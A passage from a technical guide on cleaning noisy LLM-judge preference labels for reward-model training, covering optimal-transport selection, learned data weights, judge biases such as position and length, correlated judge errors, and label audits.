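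Loss-based cleaning keeps most near-ties. When the predicted gap is near zero, the loss is about 0.69 whichever response is labeled as preferred, and the highest losses come from pairs that the model confidently ranks opposite to their labels. A scaled margin, by contrast, mainly removes near-ties.

### Optimal-transport selection

SelectiveRM judges a label partly by the predictions for similar responses. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching one set of points with another at the lowest total cost. Here, matching the label of response i with the model's prediction for response j costs

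‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where z is the frozen representation of a response, r its label, r̂ the model's prediction and ℓ the prediction loss. Each training step has three parts:

1. Calculate the cost of every possible match in the batch.
2. Find the cheapest set of matches that uses only a share κ of the total weight.
3. Update the model on the matched labels, in proportion to their weights.

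Matching a label carries a larger penalty when the label contradicts the predictions for similar responses, so such a label usually stays unmatched and has no effect in that step. Unlike a correction with one flip rate, the method allows some kinds of response to have noisier labels than others. It assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than false labels do. The best κ was close to one minus the share of false labels, so the developer still has to estimate that share.

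Most of the improvement came from dropping labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.072 when the method had to match every label and 0.062 when it could drop some based on prediction loss alone. Adding the similarity between responses lowered it to 0.057. Errors also fell by 24% to 30% with six other language models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.745, compared with 0.727 with ordinary reward-model training.

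The paper's theoretical guarantee bounds the error only on the labels the method selects, so it doesn't cover unusual responses that the method drops. The paper's experiments also use single responses rather than pairs. A developer could represent each pair by the difference between its two responses, but no result shows how well the method would then handle near-ties. Two pairs on opposite sides of a tie can have nearly the same representation but different correct labels.

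### Learned data weights

A developer who has a small set of trusted pairs can use it to set the weights of the other pairs. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) multiply the Bradley–Terry loss of each training pair by a weight w_i ≥ 0. After training, they calculate how a small increase in each weight would have changed the loss on the trusted pairs. They lower the weight if the increase would have raised that loss and raise the weight if it would have reduced the loss. They then set any negative weights to zero and repeat the process.

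Calculating this through an entire training run is expensive, so Driss and colleagues update the weights after shorter segments. Looking only a step or so ahead is cheaper still, but worked much worse. To handle large or growing datasets, they also learn a rule that predicts a weight from features of the pair:

w = log(1 + exp(ψ₀ + ψ · features)).

In one experiment, they trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences collected by Arena, a public platform for comparing chatbots. The trusted set contained 6,796 pairs about mathematics, science and programming, and they held out another 6,796 for testing. Learned weights reduced the test loss by 15%, to 0.578. The best method that selected a subset of the pairs instead of weighting them reached a loss of 0.619.

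The unweighted loss was about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair even odds. Much of the gain may therefore come from favouring technical questions, and less from removing wrong labels. A developer with thousands of trusted pairs should also test training on them directly, as Driss and colleagues did for comparison.

This approach needs no model of the noise and can reduce the influence of systematic errors if the trusted labels don't share them. It keeps a near-tie if training on it improves the model's performance on the trusted pairs. If the trusted set contains only obvious winners, the learned weights may undervalue close comparisons.

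### Combining these methods with a scaled margin

| Method | What the developer must know | Main assumption | Extra cost | Treatment of near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled margin | Standard error of each gap | Little systematic error | Repeated scores | Drops most of them |
| Label smoothing | Approximate flip rate | Same flip rate for all pairs | None | Same target as for clear pairs |
| Flip-rate correction | Flip rate | Same flip rate for all pairs | More labels | Inflates their gaps |
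| Constant loss margin | Nothing | Every label marks a clear winner | None | Inflates their gaps |
| Strength-based loss margin | Annotated strength | Levels equally far apart | Strength annotations | Requires a small lead |
| Uncertainty-normalised margin | Annotated strength | Auxiliary models' shortfalls reflect noise | Five auxiliary models | Small lead, weaker pull on noisy prompts |
| Mean and variance | A way to fix the scale | Normal variation | Possibly extra labels | Small gap or large variance |
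| Discarding high-loss pairs | Share of false labels | Confident predictions are right | Brief extra training, or a second model | Keeps most of them |
| Optimal transport | Share of false labels | Similar responses have similar labels | Matching in every batch | Untested on pairs |
| Learned data weights | Trusted pairs | Trusted pairs represent the intended use | Repeated training | Depends on the trusted pairs |

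A scaled margin combines well with methods that address a different source of error. For example, if a software fault swapped the two responses in 3% of records after labelling, the margin couldn't correct for the swaps, because they don't depend on the measured gap. A corrected loss with ε = 0.03 could account for them.

Using the same correction for measurement error would count that error twice. At k = 1 in the running example, 12% of the remaining labels are false. For pairs with a true gap of half a standard error, the margin has already raised the learned gap from 0.81 to 1.53, and a corrected loss with ε = 0.12 would raise it again, to about 2.5. A constant loss margin would also add to the inflation. Smoothing shrinks the learned gap and can partly offset the inflation, but it moves a soft label that already reflects the measurement error too close to 0.5. With ε = 0.25, a target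 of 0.76 would become 0.63.

Scaling the loss by the standard error after filtering also penalises noisy pairs twice. In the earlier example of factual answers and essays, essays made up 17% of the pairs left after filtering at k = 2. If the whole-residual form then used q = 0.5 for factual pairs and q = 2 for essays, each essay pair would have a quarter of the influence of a factual pair near the threshold, so essays would supply about 5% of the training signal.

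Loss-based cleaning is safer when the developer uses the measured gaps to limit which labels it can remove. A label whose measured gap is five standard errors is very unlikely to be a random mistake, so if the reward model predicts the opposite preference, either the judge is biased or the model is wrong and can learn from the label. The developer can exempt such pairs from automatic removal and clean only those with gaps nearer the margin. The assumed share of false labels should then be the share left after filtering.

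Learned data weights can replace the margin. The developer keeps all the measured pairs and gives the weighting rule both |M|/s and s as features. The rule can then learn to give small gaps little weight if they mislead the reward model, and to keep noisy essays if they remain useful despite their large standard errors.

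## Checking the assumptions and auditing the labels

A scaled margin depends on five assumptions: the scores are independent, their errors average to zero, the variance estimate is sound, averages of scores are close to normally distributed, and each response has a single true reward. When one fails, the labels can be much less reliable than the value of k suggests. The developer can detect some failures by repeating the measurement, but others only by comparing the labels with an independent source.

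### Independence

Averaging n scores divides the error variance by n only if the scores' errors are independent. They aren't independent when a developer asks for several scores in one reply, because the earlier scores can influence the later ones. They also aren't independent when a provider answers a repeated request from a cache.

Suppose the errors of any two of a response's five scores have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the usual σ²/5. The five scores also lie closer together than independent scores would, so their sample variance averages only 0.8σ². The true standard error is therefore √(1.8/0.8) = 1.5 times the estimated one. A pair with no true gap passes k = 2 about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

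To check for this, the developer can score some responses in several separate sessions. If the scores are independent, the variance of the session means should be about the within-session variance divided by the number of scores per session. In the example, it would be 2.25 times as large.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. With n judges and an average correlation r, the panel is worth about

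n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges, which here is 3.5. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on a 400-pair subset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 judges. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised its worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges alone still did better, at 93.3%.

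Other panels show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Errors are even more correlated when the votes all come from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries that use a single Qwen3 model. As n grows, the formula above approaches 1/r, so no number of these votes is worth more than 1.06 independent ones.

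### Errors that do not average to zero

Suppose the judge overrates the longer of two equally good responses by 0.5 points, and its individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. With n scores per response, the standard error of the gap between their mean scores is s = √(2/n). At k = 2, the longer response is labeled as preferred with probability Φ(0.5/s − 2).

| Scores per response | Standard error of the gap | Longer response labelled better | Shorter response labelled better |
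|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 64 | 0.18 | 80% | under 0.1% |
| 128 | 0.13 | 98% | under 0.1% |

An unbiased judge would label each response the winner 2.3% of the time at every n. Here, the bias stays at 0.5 while extra scores shrink the margin, so the longer response eventually wins "significantly" almost every time.

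If the longer response is really worse by 0.2, it still scores 0.3 higher on average. With four scores per response, 6% of such pairs get a false preference, rising to 66% with 128 scores.

Suppose every pair in a dataset has this bias, length is unrelated to quality, and true gaps have a standard deviation of 1. With no measurement noise and no minimum gap, 19% of labels would be false, all of them in favour of the longer response. A fixed minimum gap of 0.5 would remove these false labels by dropping every pair in which the shorter response is better by less than one point. The longer response would then be preferred in 76% of the remaining labels, so the reward model could learn to favour length even though every label is correct. A developer who knows the size of the bias can avoid this by subtracting it from each measured gap. If the bias varies unpredictably between pairs with a standard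 deviation of σ_b, the developer can use √(s² + σ_b²) as the standard error, which never falls below σ_b.

**Position bias** arises only when the judge sees both responses in one call. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges and measured how far each judge's choices between the first and second position departed from an even split. On MT-Bench, the departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 8 points. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so repeating its calls alone would have revealed hardly any noise. Norman and colleagues switched off the reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, which may have changed the models' bias.

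In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) concludes instead that position bias is negligible in five judges. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured one position by 12.5 points in Norman and colleagues' test. Soumik used pairs of identical responses and allowed ties. A judge that detects that the two texts are the same will probably return a tie even if it has a position bias, so close but different responses make a better test.

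The developer should score each pair equally often in both orders. If going first raises either response's score by the same amount, the advantage cancels in the mean gap. The developer should treat one call in each order as a single round and calculate the standard error from the variation between rounds.

**Length and style.** Soumik also tested the judges on 50 pairs, each with an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, intended to be equally good. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect, with every judge favouring headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content, by +0.10 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 such pairs, two people chose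 the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The samples are small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the length scores show that a correction estimated for one judge can have the wrong sign for another.

Word count may also be the wrong thing to correct for. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) added authoritative-sounding clauses without content to some statements and obvious filler to others. Several of its 15 judges gave higher scores for the clauses, but filler lowered scores. Correcting a judge with little bias can do harm. For Claude Haiku, correction reduced the share of the truly best items ranked at the top from 0.93 to 0.87. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with raw response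 length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict. These correlations are smaller than the value of about 0.02 that chance alone would typically produce with 2,391 comparisons, so something in the calculation may have cancelled a real effect.

**Wording and choice of judge.** *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two judges on the same ten questions under two equivalent prompts, collecting 20 votes per judge on each question and prompt. The new wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs, though chance could explain some of the changes on borderline questions. The two judges also reached different majority verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, including three where one judge called a tie. Presentation also affected scores in a study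 by Zheng and colleagues, where rewording caused 2.6 times as much variance as exact repetition for medium- and high-quality plans for eight travellers. Scoring against a fixed rubric roughly halved the variance from rewording for Gemini-3-Flash, from 1.57 to 0.82.

Varying the prompt wording or the judge between calls turns part of this bias into random error, but biases that all the judges share remain. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates the bias specific to each judge from random noise. Suppose the judges' individual biases have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the random noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1. The mean of twelve calls to one judge then has a standard error of 0.58, while the mean of three calls to each of four judges has a standard error of 0.38.

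### Measuring the bias

Judge scores alone cannot show whether longer responses win because they are better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore calls a human-labelled calibration set essential. For pairs, the developer can fit a simple regression to the trusted labels:

log-odds that A is better = a × M + b × L,

where M is the measured gap and L is A's extra length in words. A negative b means that the judge overrates length, by −b/a points per word. With a = 2 and b = −0.005, for example, 200 extra words are worth half a point. When gaps are noisy, any real tendency for longer answers to be better makes this estimate of the bias too small.

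*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a similar method for comparing language models. It fits a curve that converts judge scores into trusted scores, with response length as an optional second input. For each new model, it tests whether the trusted scores differ from the converted ones on average. On 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as the trusted source, the test flagged a deliberately unhelpful model whose trusted scores were 0.31 lower than the curve predicted. The usual 95% confidence intervals around raw judge scores missed the trusted average in all 50 runs, but with calibration about 95% of the intervals contained it. A developer can run the same test by topic or length instead of by model. However, a reference such as GPT-5 may share biases with the judge.

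### The variance estimate

Too few scores, too many identical scores, and repeats that leave out a source of noise all make the standard error wrong. One check catches most of these problems. The developer measures a sample of pairs twice, under conditions as different as those the standard error is supposed to cover, and calculates

(M₁ − M₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

for each pair, where M₁ and M₂ are the two measured gaps and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors. With pooled variances, these values should have a standard deviation of about 1. If it is 1.5, the standard errors are too small and a nominal k of 2 is really 1.33. The developer should repeat the check for each type of task, because standard errors that are too large for factual questions and too small for essays can look right on average.

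### Averages that are not normal

Judges often score near the top of the scale, which leaves far more room for low outliers than for high ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, two of the 70-billion-parameter judges scored even responses that GPT-4 had rejected between 7 and 8 out of 10 on average.

Suppose response A gets a 9 in 90% of calls and a 4 in the other 10%, while response B gets an 8 or a 9 with equal probability. Both have a long-run average of 8.5. With four scores each, A gets four 9s 66% of the time, which gives it a sample variance of zero. A beats B by the k = 2 margin in 21% of cases, while B beats A by that margin in 0.4%. The margin favours the response with occasional low scores because small samples usually miss them.

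A simulation with stored scores can show how often ties pass the planned margin and which kinds of response win them. The developer scores a few dozen responses about 30 times each, then subtracts each response's average from its scores so that every pair is a tie. The developer then repeatedly draws n scores from each of two responses and records whether the pair passes the margin and which response wins. If too many ties pass, the developer can raise k or n, or use pooled variances.

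### When there is no single true reward

If each response has a single reward, then whenever A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Labels made from average scores always satisfy this, even if the underlying preferences don't, but direct comparisons between responses can reveal the inconsistency.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare pairs drawn from six answers to each of 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. When all six answers came from one model, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory judgments in nearly a quarter of cases. Across judges, contradictions were about three times as common for these closely matched answers as for answers of widely varying quality. Human annotators contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Position bias and random error cause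 some of these contradictions, so the developer should look for cycles that remain after averaging over both orders.

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things, even when each is consistent. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. From reading samples of these pairs, the researchers inferred that level of detail played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. The causes are their own inferences, so the percentages are rough. A direct test is to ask the same people again. If they repeat their choices but still differ from one another, the disagreement is not measurement error.

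Filtering such pairs favours the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer a concise answer by one point and 30% prefer a detailed one by one point. Eight people rate each pair, and the developer treats their disagreement as noise. At k = 2, a pair passes only if at least seven of the eight agree. The concise answer is labelled the better one 26% of the time and the detailed answer 0.1% of the time, so 99.5% of the labels follow the majority and a 70–30 split looks almost unanimous. The same filter keeps 94% of the pairs on which 95% of people agree, so contested subjects also become rarer in the training data.

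When an AI judge labels the pairs, contested ones may stay in the dataset with labels that reflect the judge's preferences. On one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether the assistant should refuse a request, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Repeated calls to the judge measure only its consistency, so the margin doesn't show whether people disagree. To preserve minority preferences, the developer can keep every annotator's label, use the share of people who prefer each response as a soft label, or train separate reward models for different groups.

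### Auditing the labels

The audit begins with a random sample of measured pairs, including those that failed the margin. The developer scores each pair again from scratch, with the same number of scores, and counts how often the measured gap changes sign. Some changes are normal because the new measurement is noisy too. If true gaps make up a share ρ of the variance in measured gaps, a pair with measured gap M and standard error s should change sign with probability

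Φ(−ρ|M| / (s√(1 + ρ))).

In the running example, the predicted rate of sign changes is 33% for all pairs, 24% for those that pass k = 1 and 15% for those that pass k = 2. The shares of false preferences are lower, at 25%, 12% and 4%, so sign changes overstate the errors. An observed rate well above the prediction suggests that the standard errors are too small or that the provider has changed the judge. Rescoring half the sample with a reworded prompt shows how much the wording contributes to the sign changes.

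Next, the developer compares the labels with an independent source. Verified outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, are best where they exist. Otherwise, people should judge the pairs without seeing the scores or the labels. Some of their disagreements with the labels will be their own mistakes. If people are wrong about a share e of pairs, independently of the judge's errors, and disagree with a share d of the labels, the share of false preferences is (d − e)/(1 − 2e). For example, if e = 10% and d = 14%, then 5% of the preferences are false. The formula doesn't correct for any bias that people and the judge share.

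This comparison should include close pairs. In Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench test, judges agreed with people on about 83% of pairs, excluding those that people called ties, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of the drop probably comes from how judges handled the ties. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but 83% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.75 if the three outcomes were equally common.

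The developer then breaks down the kept fraction by topic, length and difficulty, and records how often the longer response wins in each group. A topic that loses nearly all its pairs may need more scores or a quota. If the longer response wins far more often in the labels than in the trusted sample, length bias is the likely cause.

Finally, the developer plots the share of false preferences against the standardised gap, |M|/s. With random error, the share falls quickly towards zero as the gap grows. The table shows the expected shares for 32 scores per response in the dataset described earlier, with and without the 0.5-point length bias.

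| Standardised gap | False preferences, no bias | False preferences, length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 47% |
| 2 | 3% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 2% |

Splitting the curve by which response is longer shows the cause. At two standard errors, half of the labels favouring the longer response are false, while almost none of those favouring the shorter one are. A curve that levels off above zero at large gaps suggests either a serious bias on some kinds of pair or mistakes in the trusted labels. With 100 trusted pairs at each point, a share of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, so only large departures will be visible.

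### Choosing k by training reward models

An audit measures the quality of the labels, but a stricter margin also leaves fewer labels and changes which pairs remain. To choose k, which sets the margin, the developer has to train reward models at several values, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and compare them.

When the comparison uses equal numbers of pairs, every model trains on as many labels as the strictest margin leaves. In the running example, k = 2 leaves about 1,570 of the 10,000 measured pairs, so the other models train on random subsets of that size. This shows how useful each kept label is. When the comparison uses equal numbers of judge calls, every model trains on all the labels its margin leaves from the same 10,000 pairs. The results show which margin makes the best use of those calls.

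The two comparisons can favour different margins. The earlier information figures for the running example imply that a kept label is worth about 1.4 unfiltered ones at k = 0.5, 1.7 at k = 1 and 1.3 at k = 2. So k = 1 should do best when the numbers of pairs are equal. When measurement cost is equal, k = 0.5 should do slightly better than no margin, and k = 2 much worse. The equal-cost comparison matters more to a developer paying for judge calls, and the equal-pairs comparison to one limited by training time.

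The earlier rules for a fair test also apply here. The developer should use unfiltered test pairs with trusted labels, report results separately for close and clear pairs, and rescale scores before comparing probabilities. Testing against the original judge's labels would favor a model that had learned that judge's biases. If annotators' preferences differ, the developer should also report accuracy for each group of annotators.

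Reward models trained with different margins may differ only slightly in accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test pairs and one of them is right on 60 of those. Its accuracy is two percentage points higher, with a standard error of one point, which is barely convincing. Training each model with several random seeds shows whether such a difference is larger than the variation between runs. Because the best of five values of k will look better than it is, the developer should confirm the chosen k on test pairs that were not used to choose it.

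A test pair counts as one observation even when a panel of judges labels it. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs with ten votes each and tested whether one set of responses was better than the other. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.
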